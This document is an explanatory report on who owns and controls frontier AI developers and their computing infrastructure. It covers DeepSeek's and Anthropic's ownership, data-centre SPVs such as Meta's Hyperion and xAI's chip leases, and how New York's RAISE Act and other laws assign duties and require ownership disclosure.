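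An outsider can use the company register to find out who controls Hangzhou Chengyan, but only by looking beyond its list of partners. Thirty-one investors joined the partnership, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and China Mobile. Liang owns 99% of its general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) explained that Liang dropped off the partnership's list of partners but kept control through the general partner. The same general partner manages the partnership that outside investors joined in the first round.

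IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports, from a check of the national register, that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million. If the whole increase belongs to the partnership Hangzhou Chengyan, it owns about 17.4% of DeepSeek. Tencent supplied 9.57% of the partnership's money, so it indirectly holds about 1.7% of DeepSeek through the partnership. CATL supplied the same share through three separate funds, of 4.92%, 4.44% and 0.20%. Listed separately, the funds look like three modest investors, but the Chinese press added their shares together within days because CATL's connection to them was public.

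IT之家 reported that Liang's direct and indirect stakes total an estimated 67.42%. His voting power could be greater, since he also directs the votes of partnerships that hold mostly other people's money. The partnership agreements, which could limit that power, are not on the register. Press reports put state-owned capital at 27% of the second round. That figure alone does not show that the state has any say in DeepSeek's decisions, because the investors entered as limited partners. DeepSeek had not confirmed the amounts raised or the terms.

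### Investors the developer cannot see

When one SPV invests in another, even the developer may not know who its final owners are. Suppose an early employee wants to sell some shares. With the developer's approval, a fund manager forms an LLC, collects money from 100 investors and buys the shares. One of those investors is a second LLC, which a different manager set up with 80 investors of its own.

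The developer's share register now lists one new name, the first LLC. If the developer made its approval conditional on seeing the LLC's membership list, it also knows the names of 99 investors and of the second LLC. It has no contract with the second LLC and no right to see that company's records, so it doesn't know who the other 80 investors are or whether any of them is also an SPV.

Other arrangements leave the register unchanged. In a forward contract, an employee takes a buyer's money now and promises to hand over the shares later, for example after the developer lists on a stock exchange. Until then the employee remains the registered owner and casts the votes, perhaps having agreed to vote as the buyer wishes. In the summer of 2025 the brokerage Robinhood gave European customers digital tokens that were linked to the value of OpenAI shares and backed by Robinhood's interest in an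 SPV. OpenAI said that the tokens were not equity, and that it had no part in the scheme and had not approved any transfer of shares. The customers had economic exposure to OpenAI but were neither its shareholders nor members of the SPV.

A simple ban on transferring shares may not stop these deals, because someone can sell an interest in an SPV without transferring the shares it holds. This helps explain why OpenAI's warning of May 2026 also covered SPVs. If a developer refuses to recognise a sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic have threatened to do, the buyer may be left with a claim against the seller or the SPV's manager but not against the developer.

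These policies give a developer grounds to reject owners it did not choose. But they may also make it harder to learn who the existing owners are, because an investor who fears that the developer will cancel a purchase has a good reason not to come forward.

### Influence that merger law does not reach

Competition authorities are among the few public bodies that examine influence without majority ownership, but they can usually act only when a transaction qualifies as a merger. British law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over another company's policy; de facto control, which means deciding that policy in practice; and a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. A purchase that takes a company up to any of these levels can count as a merger.

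The material influence test is broad by international standards. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) generally presumes material influence when an investor has more than 25% of the votes, because that is enough to block resolutions that need a 75% majority. It may also investigate holdings of 15% or more, and it takes board seats, commercial contracts and financing into account.

The CMA applied this test to Microsoft and OpenAI in a decision of March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, when it made its first large investment. That deal was long past the four-month deadline for a review, so the CMA considered whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Vaithyanathan lists the CMA's evidence of influence, which included billions of dollars of investment, informal access to OpenAI's governance, an exclusive licence to its intellectual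 property, and Microsoft's position as its only supplier of computing power. But OpenAI had recently found other investors and gained the right to obtain computing power elsewhere. The CMA decided that Microsoft had considerable influence but not control, and that there was therefore no merger to review.

Vaithyanathan argues that later events weaken this reasoning, because OpenAI did not become independent and Microsoft emerged with a disclosed stake of about 27%. But the evidence is mixed, since Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts in the same restructuring, and the Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the board. The CMA's finding that Microsoft lacked control still looks reasonable. But Microsoft built up material influence over several years, and no merger authority ever decided whether that influence was harmful.

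By Vaithyanathan's count, authorities in four jurisdictions had examined eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law, for varying reasons. In 2024, the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's British revenue and the two companies' combined market share were too low. Brazil, however, used a discretionary power to order a review of Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection because the arrangement resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance.

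Anthropic's prospectus shows how much influence might come from contracts alone. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no general vote, so a test of control based on votes would not count their stake. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least 121.3 billion dollars with Google and 110 billion with Amazon over the next several years, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The three cloud companies keep a fee on each sale and can see Anthropic's prices there, and Amazon and Google also sell competing models. Anthropic warned investors that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

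A supplier with this much of a developer's business could put pressure on it without owning any of its shares, though Zinner cautions that the existence of contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them. Anthropic can also play three large cloud companies off against one another, as OpenAI did when it reduced its dependence on Microsoft. Vaithyanathan, who favours earlier intervention, concedes that a merger test broad enough to cover scattered influence would also cover ordinary investment.

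### What a stock-market listing reveals

Anthropic's listing is the best available evidence of how much a private developer can leave undisclosed. In June 2026, five months before the shares began trading, Fortune (2026) could report Google's stake of roughly 14% only because it had appeared in court documents. Amazon's percentage and the terms on which its loans to Anthropic would convert into shares were undisclosed. The final prospectus gave both companies' stakes to a tenth of a percentage point. It also disclosed that Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if Amazon converted all its notes, which a contractual cap currently prevents.

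The more important disclosures about control were in the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its registration statement. The exhibits included a list of subsidiaries, the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish how large that majority had to be.

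Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two of Anthropic's IPO exhibits were irrevocable proxies, which give Dario Amodei the votes on shares owned by two charities. The charities keep the economic interest, so a shareholder list without the proxies would wrongly credit those votes to them.

Other exhibits covered suppliers' financing. Broadcom agreed to lend up to 42 billion dollars, which an Anthropic subsidiary can use only to pay Broadcom rent on chips. Google can make up to 30 billion dollars of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing them. It also blacked out chip prices and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. American rules permit a company to withhold contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers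 immaterial to investors.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at 83 dollars each. Most of the new owners' names will never appear on its share register, because American brokers hold their customers' shares through a central depository, whose nominee, Cede & Co., is the registered owner of most listed stock. Securities law requires investors to identify themselves if they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Below that level, a listed developer may know as little about its final owners as a private one does about the investors behind an SPV.

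## Data centres and chips owned by special-purpose vehicles

Investors can learn from a prospectus who controls an AI developer, but the buildings and chips the developer uses may belong to somebody else. Outside investors often pay for them and hold them through SPVs. Meta, which develops AI models, has published unusually full details of one such arrangement for Hyperion, a data centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

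### Who put what into Hyperion

Meta (2025) announced in October that it had formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Meta put in the land and the unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about 7 billion dollars in cash, and the venture paid Meta about 3 billion. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Each side promised to pay its share of about 27 billion dollars in development costs, or about 21.6 billion for the funds and 5.4 billion for Meta.

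Blue Owl's side borrowed to do this through Beignet Investor LLC, a holding company that owns the 80% stake and sold 27.3 billion dollars of bonds, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Beignet, not Meta, owes this money. PIMCO, a large bond investor, was among the buyers. The bonds have maturities of about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

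Meta manages the construction, will manage the property, and has leased every building on the campus, starting in 2029. Each lease has an initial term of four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to the SEC, the initial leases commit it to about 12.31 billion dollars in rent. That is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so the bondholders would have risked large losses if Meta left after four years.

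Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's residual value to the venture for the first 16 years of operations. The guarantee sets a threshold value for each property, and the thresholds total about 28 billion dollars at first and fall over time. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's market value and its threshold. Suppose Meta left the whole campus in 2033, when the thresholds totalled 25 billion dollars, and every building was worth less than its threshold, for a combined value of 15 billion. Meta would owe the venture up to 10 billion. Meta considers a payment unlikely and has recorded no liability for one.

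Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss from the venture at 45.99 billion dollars:

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Value of Meta's 20% stake in its accounts | 2.37 |
| Initial lease commitments | 12.31 |
| Maximum guarantee | About 28 |
| Future contributions to development costs (the remainder) | About 3.3 |

This is a worst case, not a forecast, and Meta would be able to use the campus in return for the rent. Even so, Meta, which owns a fifth of the venture, could lose about 1.7 times the venture's development budget.

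Hyperion's structure is complex, but it does not conceal Meta's role. Meta's public announcements and filings give the ownership split, the guarantee and the maximum loss. They do not name the investors in Blue Owl's funds, and Beignet sold its bonds privately, so the public knows less about that side of the deal.

Meta has since repeated the approach. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had led a $12 billion debt sale for the Texas data centre and would own 80% of the facility.

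### Whose accounts the venture belongs in

Blue Owl's funds have 80% of the venture, so a simple ownership test would make it theirs. American accounting rules apply a different test to a variable interest entity (VIE), an entity whose voting rights are a poor guide to who controls it. A company must consolidate a VIE, meaning that it reports the entity's assets and debts as its own, if it meets two conditions:

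- **Power:** it can direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- **Exposure:** it must absorb losses, or has a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

The test grew out of the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in 2001. Enron had moved debts and losses into entities that it left out of its accounts. Accounting practice at the time allowed a company to leave out such an entity if an outsider put in equity worth as little as 3% of the entity's assets. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, told companies to consolidate such an entity if they bore most of its expected losses or stood to receive most of its expected gains. The board replaced that calculation with the present two-part test in 2009, after the financial crisis.

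Meta's only reason for not consolidating the Hyperion venture is that it lacks the necessary power over it. Meta concluded that the decisions that most affect the venture's performance are those about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings. It cannot make those decisions, so it is not what accountants call the primary beneficiary.

A sensible argument for this view is that Meta's rent for the first four years is set by contract, so property management will have little effect on the venture's income. If Meta then leaves, the value of the $27 billion campus will depend on whether anyone else wants it.

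Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion and gave the 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, the normal clean result. But it listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for issues that require the auditor's especially difficult or subjective judgement. The Wall Street Journal columnist Jonathan Weil, who had questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, called this a red flag. In *Beyond the hype*, deepquarry and McKenna reply that the label is not evidence of aggressive accounting. They argue that EY was telling investors the question was hard, and that it would not have given a clean opinion if it thought Meta had answered it wrongly.

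The critics also have arguments that don't depend on EY's label. Weil pointed out that the campus is built to Meta's specifications, and found it implausible that other tenants could easily take its place. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a finance magazine, argues that the accounting is hard to reconcile with the risk that bond buyers thought they were taking. Others, cited in Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, think Meta's expertise gives it control in practice. Meta's own argument also contains some tension. If Meta renews its leases for 20 years, nobody will need to remarket the campus in that time. If it leaves early and the remarketing goes badly, its guarantee will cover much of the loss.

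On balance, Meta's treatment looks like a permissible reading of the rule, because a tenant that declines to renew is using a right under its own lease, not making the venture's decisions. But the critics are right that Meta carries far more of the economic risk than its 20% stake or its balance sheet suggests. Its guarantee would have counted for more under the 2003 test, which depended on who bore the losses. *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron's Footsteps?* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) takes the Enron comparison further, but Meta publishes a figure for what it might owe, whereas Enron's investors could not work out from its accounts how much it might owe through its entities.

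SEC staff told an accounting conference in December 2025 that AI data centres raise difficult questions about consolidation. Companies can consult the SEC's accountants confidentially, so outsiders do not know whether Meta did. In July 2026 a lawyer requested any correspondence between Meta and the SEC, according to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*. Consolidation also matters outside accounting, because some public company identifiers rely on it to record a company's parent.

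### Renting the chips

The Hyperion budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, whereas xAI used an SPV for the chips. Under a plan that Verdict described in October 2025, an SPV would buy Nvidia processors for Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and lease them to xAI for five years. The SPV would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and borrow up to $12.5 billion. Its lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other assets. xAI owned the land, as IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* noted, and the SPV would not pay for the site's energy supply.

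One such vehicle is Valor Compute Infrastructure, a limited partnership managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* announces the partnership's purchase of $5.4 billion of equipment to lease to an xAI subsidiary. Funds run by Apollo, another investment firm, led $3.5 billion of the financing. Nvidia, which makes the chips, joined as a limited partner, so it has a stake in the rent as well as the income from selling the chips. Under a triple net lease, the subsidiary pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the partnership can own the chips without running them.

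Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a director of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In its prospectus, SpaceX disclosed three equipment leases between an xAI subsidiary and Valor, with payments totalling about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. This guarantee undoes part of the separation in the original plan, because Valor can seek payment from the wider group if the xAI subsidiary defaults.

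Companies account for some of these deals very differently from Hyperion. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that the xAI subsidiary sold chips to Valor and leased them back, but kept effective control of them. This made the deal a "failed sale leaseback", which accountants treat as a loan with the chips as collateral, so SpaceX's balance sheet showed about 9 billion dollars of debt to Valor. The treatment is in the filing, as World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* also reports. Roytburg only infers that SpaceX had wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet and that its auditor, PwC, refused.

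Meta had to determine who controls an entity, while SpaceX had to determine who controls a set of machines. These questions could have different answers for the same data centre, so the contrast does not show that PwC was stricter than EY.

SpaceX's disclosure also leaves it unclear whether the price of the Valor leases was fair. The company states that some of its dealings with Tesla, which Musk also runs, were on terms no less favourable than an unrelated party would have offered, but it makes no such statement about the leases. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that the omission could mean SpaceX was paying more than it would pay an unrelated firm.

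Other filings show who owns the chips and how much the owner borrowed to buy them, but not whose models run on them. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, borrows against contracts with particular customers. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the company had blacked out the customers' names for two of its loans. One was an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, and press reports identified the customer as Meta.

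### Project companies and nondisclosure agreements

Meta was open about Hyperion's financing, but it used an unfamiliar company name in the earlier planning. When the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulators to approve new gas-fired power plants for the campus, Entergy's customer was Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary. The city of El Paso dealt with another Meta subsidiary, Wurldwide LLC.

A developer forms an LLC for one site, and the LLC buys or options the land, applies for permits and negotiates for power and tax breaks. Residents can often read the applications, but they see only the LLC's name, and the public record may not identify its owner. Some local officials know who is behind the project because the developer has told them, but those who have signed a nondisclosure agreement cannot tell anyone else.

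Developers have ordinary reasons for this secrecy. Stacie McDonald, whose marketing firm works for them, gave several in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). A developer still comparing sites does not want competing towns to know which properties it is considering. It may also want to protect its financing plans, its engineering designs and the names of possible tenants. McDonald also called a data centre "the worst kept secret ever", because construction workers soon tell the whole town anyway.

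By then it may be too late for residents to influence the deal. A Gulf States Newsroom investigation in March 2026 found that dozens of elected officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs for large projects, including Meta's data centre in the northeast of the state and Amazon's in the northwest. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that NDAs covered a technology company's talks with state and local officials in Boyce, Louisiana, where the project took residents by surprise. In Wisconsin, NDAs kept four of seven major data centre projects secret, and some officials had known about proposals for more than a year, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

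Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena points out that these promises do not always cover agreements that a company's partners or contractors sign. OpenAI's partners on a project in Wisconsin, for example, have two confidentiality agreements with a state agency. A promise from the eventual user of a data centre therefore offers less assurance when a separate company develops the site.

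Legislatures have moved more slowly. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states proposed bans on these NDAs, but by late August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a measure (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Delaware's *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would prohibit state and local bodies from signing NDAs that withhold information about data centres of 100 megawatts or more from the public. The state's House passed it 37 to 3 in June (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). Florida enacted a law in May that makes data centres pay their own utility costs but does not ban NDAs with state agencies (Florida Phoenix, *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, 2026).

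A ban on NDAs can also prohibit ordinary promises of confidentiality. According to News From The States, North Dakota's governor objected that a bill would let the state-owned bank promise confidentiality to a farm seeking a loan but not to an ethanol plant. Legislators proposed an amendment to exempt information that state law already protects.

No state appears to have passed a law in 2026 that requires a data centre's developer to name the end user. Delaware's bill is weaker. It would stop officials from promising confidentiality, but they could not disclose the tenant's name if the developer never told them. Some developers also start building before they have signed a tenant, so there may be no one to name yet. To be useful for AI oversight, a naming rule would have to apply again whenever the tenant changed.

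### Who can start or stop a training run

The owner of a data centre building is often the least important party for AI safety. A training run is a program that runs across thousands of chips at once, and the engineers who start it need the code, the data and permission to use the machines. A fund that owns the building and its cooling system has none of these, though it may have some power over access to the site.

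| | Who owns the site | Who owns the chips | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, from 2029 | The joint venture | Probably Meta | Meta |
| Colossus 2 | xAI owns the land | Valor's partnership owns some; xAI leases them | xAI |
| Colossus capacity that Anthropic rents | SpaceX's group | SpaceX's group or firms that lease chips to it | Anthropic |

The entry for Hyperion's chips is an inference. The venture's budget does not include servers, and Meta had about 106 billion dollars of servers and network equipment among its own assets in March 2026. Stan (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, put the cost of the campus at more than 50 billion dollars by July, well above the venture's 27 billion.

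The accounting test therefore identifies a different company from the one that matters for safety. Meta left the venture out of its accounts because it does not control the remarketing of the campus. Remarketing decisions could make or lose billions for the investors, but they do not affect which model Meta trains in the meantime. Meta also manages the property, so the people running the building and those running the model will answer to the same company. Site ownership matters more for other harms, such as pollution from the gas turbines at xAI's data centres.

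Anthropic's deal with SpaceX separates the owner from the user more sharply, because the two companies compete. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centres for 1.25 billion dollars a month, Fortune reported. Google later rented about 110,000 chips for 920 million dollars a month. Anthropic can use its capacity both to train models and to run them for customers, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). If Valor owns any of the chips Anthropic uses, SpaceX leases them from Valor and Anthropic decides what to run on them.

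Some of these parties could stop a training run much faster than others. Anthropic's engineers can stop the program within minutes. Whoever operates the data centre can cut the power or the network connection just as fast, though doing so without good reason would probably breach the contract. SpaceX can also act lawfully but more slowly by ending the agreement, which SpaceWar reported either side can do on 90 days' notice. A chip owner or lender would usually have to wait for a missed payment or another default before it could take back the equipment, and a building's owner would have to end the lease.

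None of these outside parties can be sure of stopping the work permanently. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, so they can resume from a recent copy on other machines. If a regulator ordered SpaceX to shut down an unsafe Anthropic training run, SpaceX could turn off its chips, but Anthropic could continue on the computing capacity it rents from Google or Amazon. An order to Anthropic would cover every site, as long as it bound whichever company in the group controls the weights.

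## Which company in a group AI law binds, and what New York makes it disclose

California and New York put their main AI safety duties on the company that trained a model, while the European Union puts its main duties on the company that brings the model to market. A corporate group can use one subsidiary to train a model, another to bring it to market and a third to hold the weights. New York's law may therefore apply to one company in the group and the EU's law to another, while some of the group's companies may have no duties under any of these laws.

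### Whom each law binds

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the New York act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendments in March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

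The two states also define the companies they regulate the same way. In the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

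An affiliate is any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This definition determines whose revenue counts but does not extend the developer's duties to its affiliates. A parent with 100 billion dollars of revenue can make a small subsidiary a large frontier developer without becoming one itself.

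Neither state's law defines "control", and the choice of test could change the result. New York's insurance law, which the same state department enforces, presumes control at 10% of the voting shares. Someone reading the RAISE Act who didn't know this might assume that control requires a majority.

A frontier developer's duties depend on its size. Every frontier developer has to publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and, in New York, report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Only a large one has to publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk or disclose its owners. The RAISE Act allows the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so it sets no penalty for smaller ones that ignore their duties.

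Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The cases below use the wording that California and New York share.

The EU's AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU has no revenue test. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the regulator a contact but does not reveal who controls the provider.

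### Four cases

| Case | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The weights move to a sister company that trained nothing | The law covers the company that trained the model, but probably not the sister | Probably covers the sister, if it releases the model under its own name |
| A joint venture has no controlling partner | A frontier developer; unclear whether it is a large one | Covered once it releases the model in the EU |
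| A new company had no revenue last year | A frontier developer, but a large one only if its affiliates had enough revenue | Covered once it releases the model in the EU |
| A landlord SPV owns the computing cluster | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose a parent owns two sister companies, a research company that trained the model and a sales company that buys the finished weights and sells access to customers. The research company is still a frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model. The sales company has trained nothing, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer, even though it is the one that could withdraw the model.

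The split also makes the research company's duties uncertain. It must produce a transparency report when it deploys a new model, meaning when it makes the model available to a "third party". If a sister company counts as a third party, the sale within the group triggers the report. If not, the only company releasing the model to outsiders is not a frontier developer. The research company must also report safety incidents involving "its" frontier models, and it could argue that a model it has sold is no longer its own. If the sales company fine-tunes the model, that computing counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Act does not make clear whether the research company's operations also count towards the sales company's total.

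The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by transferring the developer's responsibilities to anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The 2026 amendments replaced that bill's definition of a developer with California's, which has no such clause. New York could still argue that the two sister companies are a single "person", because its definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That argument would be reasonable if the same executives ran both companies, but no court has tested it yet.

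In the EU, the sales company might argue that it neither developed the model nor had someone else develop it. This argument would be weak if the group built the model for the sales company to sell.

The joint venture is harder to classify. Two technology companies each own half of it, and each can veto the other's proposals. New York's definition of a person expressly includes joint ventures, so the venture is a frontier developer as soon as it begins training. But if control means the power to direct decisions without the other partner's consent, neither partner is an affiliate, and the venture could avoid the duties of a large frontier developer even if its partners had hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. If a veto or 10% of the votes is enough for control, both partners are affiliates and the venture is a large frontier developer from the start.

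A new company may train a frontier model with billions of dollars from investors, but that money does not count as revenue. If its sales reached 2 billion dollars in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. An established group cannot get the same delay by forming a new subsidiary, because the revenue of its other companies counts too. A founder who controls another large business cannot get it either, because an individual is also a "person" and can put two companies under common control. If these laws had existed when Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, xAI would probably have become a large frontier developer with its first frontier model, because Musk also controlled X.

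The landlord SPV is the clearest of the four. It supplies the computing power, but its tenant trains the model. Valor's partnership, which owns some of xAI's chips, and the Hyperion joint venture are therefore outside the American definitions. If the developer's parent also controls the landlord, the landlord is an affiliate, but this only adds its revenue to the total. Leaving landlords out matters little when a fund only owns the building, but it is more serious when the landlord also runs the machines, because neither state requires it to record whose models it hosts or to cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

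### What section 1428 requires

Unlike SB 53, New York law makes a developer name its owners. The requirement is in section 1428 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must include the developer's trading names, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts.

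The disclosure must also list the developer's owners, and the ownership threshold depends on whether the company is public. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the list must include everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list need only include current beneficial owners of at least 50%.

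The two rules overlap for a private subsidiary of a listed company. The 5% rule applies because the subsidiary is privately held, and the 50% rule applies because its parent is public. The legislature probably meant the 50% rule to prevail, because otherwise that rule's reference to public parents would have very little effect. The section is also confusing because it refers several times to "such owner" without having mentioned an owner.

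The 50% threshold makes sense because securities law already requires large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves. But the New York list will be least informative about some of the largest developers.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. Requiring renewal after a transfer is useful in the sister-company case, because New York would learn that the weights had moved even though the recipient might not have to file its own statement.

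The office that runs the scheme can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or fails to correct false information. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest large frontier developer. The attorney general may be able to seek larger penalties. The Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for each later one, when a large frontier developer fails to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. An ownership statement seems to fit that description, and under section 1428 the daily penalty is in addition to any others.

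The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but the section does not require it to name their owners. Members of the public might be able to obtain the ownership lists anyway, because the Act does not exempt ownership statements from New York's freedom of information law, as it does safety incident reports and internal risk assessments. A developer could still invoke that law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

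### An undefined term and a new office

The Act does not define "beneficially own" or specify whether an "interest" is a share of the profits, the votes or either. The list may contain "persons or entities", so a developer could list an SPV without naming anyone behind it. Investor S, who split a stake in developer D among six vehicles with 4.7% each, would appear only if "beneficially own" covers shares held indirectly and the office adds the six holdings together.

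Anthropic's disclosure depends heavily on these definitions. It is now a listed company, so it should file under the 50% rule. Amazon and Google are well below that threshold. The founders' LLC has a narrow majority of the general shareholder vote but no economic interest, so it belongs on the list only if votes count as an interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has neither such a majority nor an economic interest. If only economic interests count, Anthropic could comply with an empty list. If it were still private, it would have to name Amazon and Google, but perhaps not the LLC or the trust, the two bodies that choose its board.

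OpenAI is still private, so its list should include the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. The five-year history should also show anyone who held 5% of the business before the October 2025 restructuring. The Act requires owners' names but not their rights, so the list need not mention that the Foundation appoints all of the directors. If OpenAI went public with roughly its current ownership, the Foundation's economic stake would be too small to meet the threshold that would then apply, and New York's list could omit the Foundation even though it controls the company.

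If xAI files under the 50% rule, it will have to name its parent, SpaceX. It would also have to name Musk if the term covers votes held through a parent. The public already knows about Musk's control and Anthropic's trust, but New York could not rely on such information being public for a less prominent developer.

The Department of Financial Services can fill many of these gaps. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sets the form of the disclosure statement, can demand information beyond the items in the Act, and can adopt rules to implement the law. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The wording of the portal's questions about ownership may matter as much as the percentages in the statute.

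DIGIT has had little time to hire staff to check the answers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, would join as deputy director. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. The department itself has more experience, though. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points to its long record of regulating cybersecurity and suggests that it may seek a similar leading role in AI. Large frontier developers will share DIGIT's costs through an annual assessment or other charges.

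### Regulating the company instead of the model

Both American laws cover a developer based on how much computing power it used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that coverage should depend instead on a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research.

Their main objection to computing thresholds is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the computing it used while answering questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although OpenAI almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it. Operations are also hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing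 that produced artificial training data. Developers would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept them below the threshold, and states might set conflicting rules. A trigger based on evidence of dangerous behaviour could be worse, because developers would have a reason not to look for that evidence.

Other risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. It might fail to protect a valuable research secret, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous through failures in the banks' own processes. They argue that drugs are different because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does later.

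They also consider rules that apply to particular uses of AI. These would cover far more businesses, most of which could not detect a flaw that arose in training. They suggest that a failed Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

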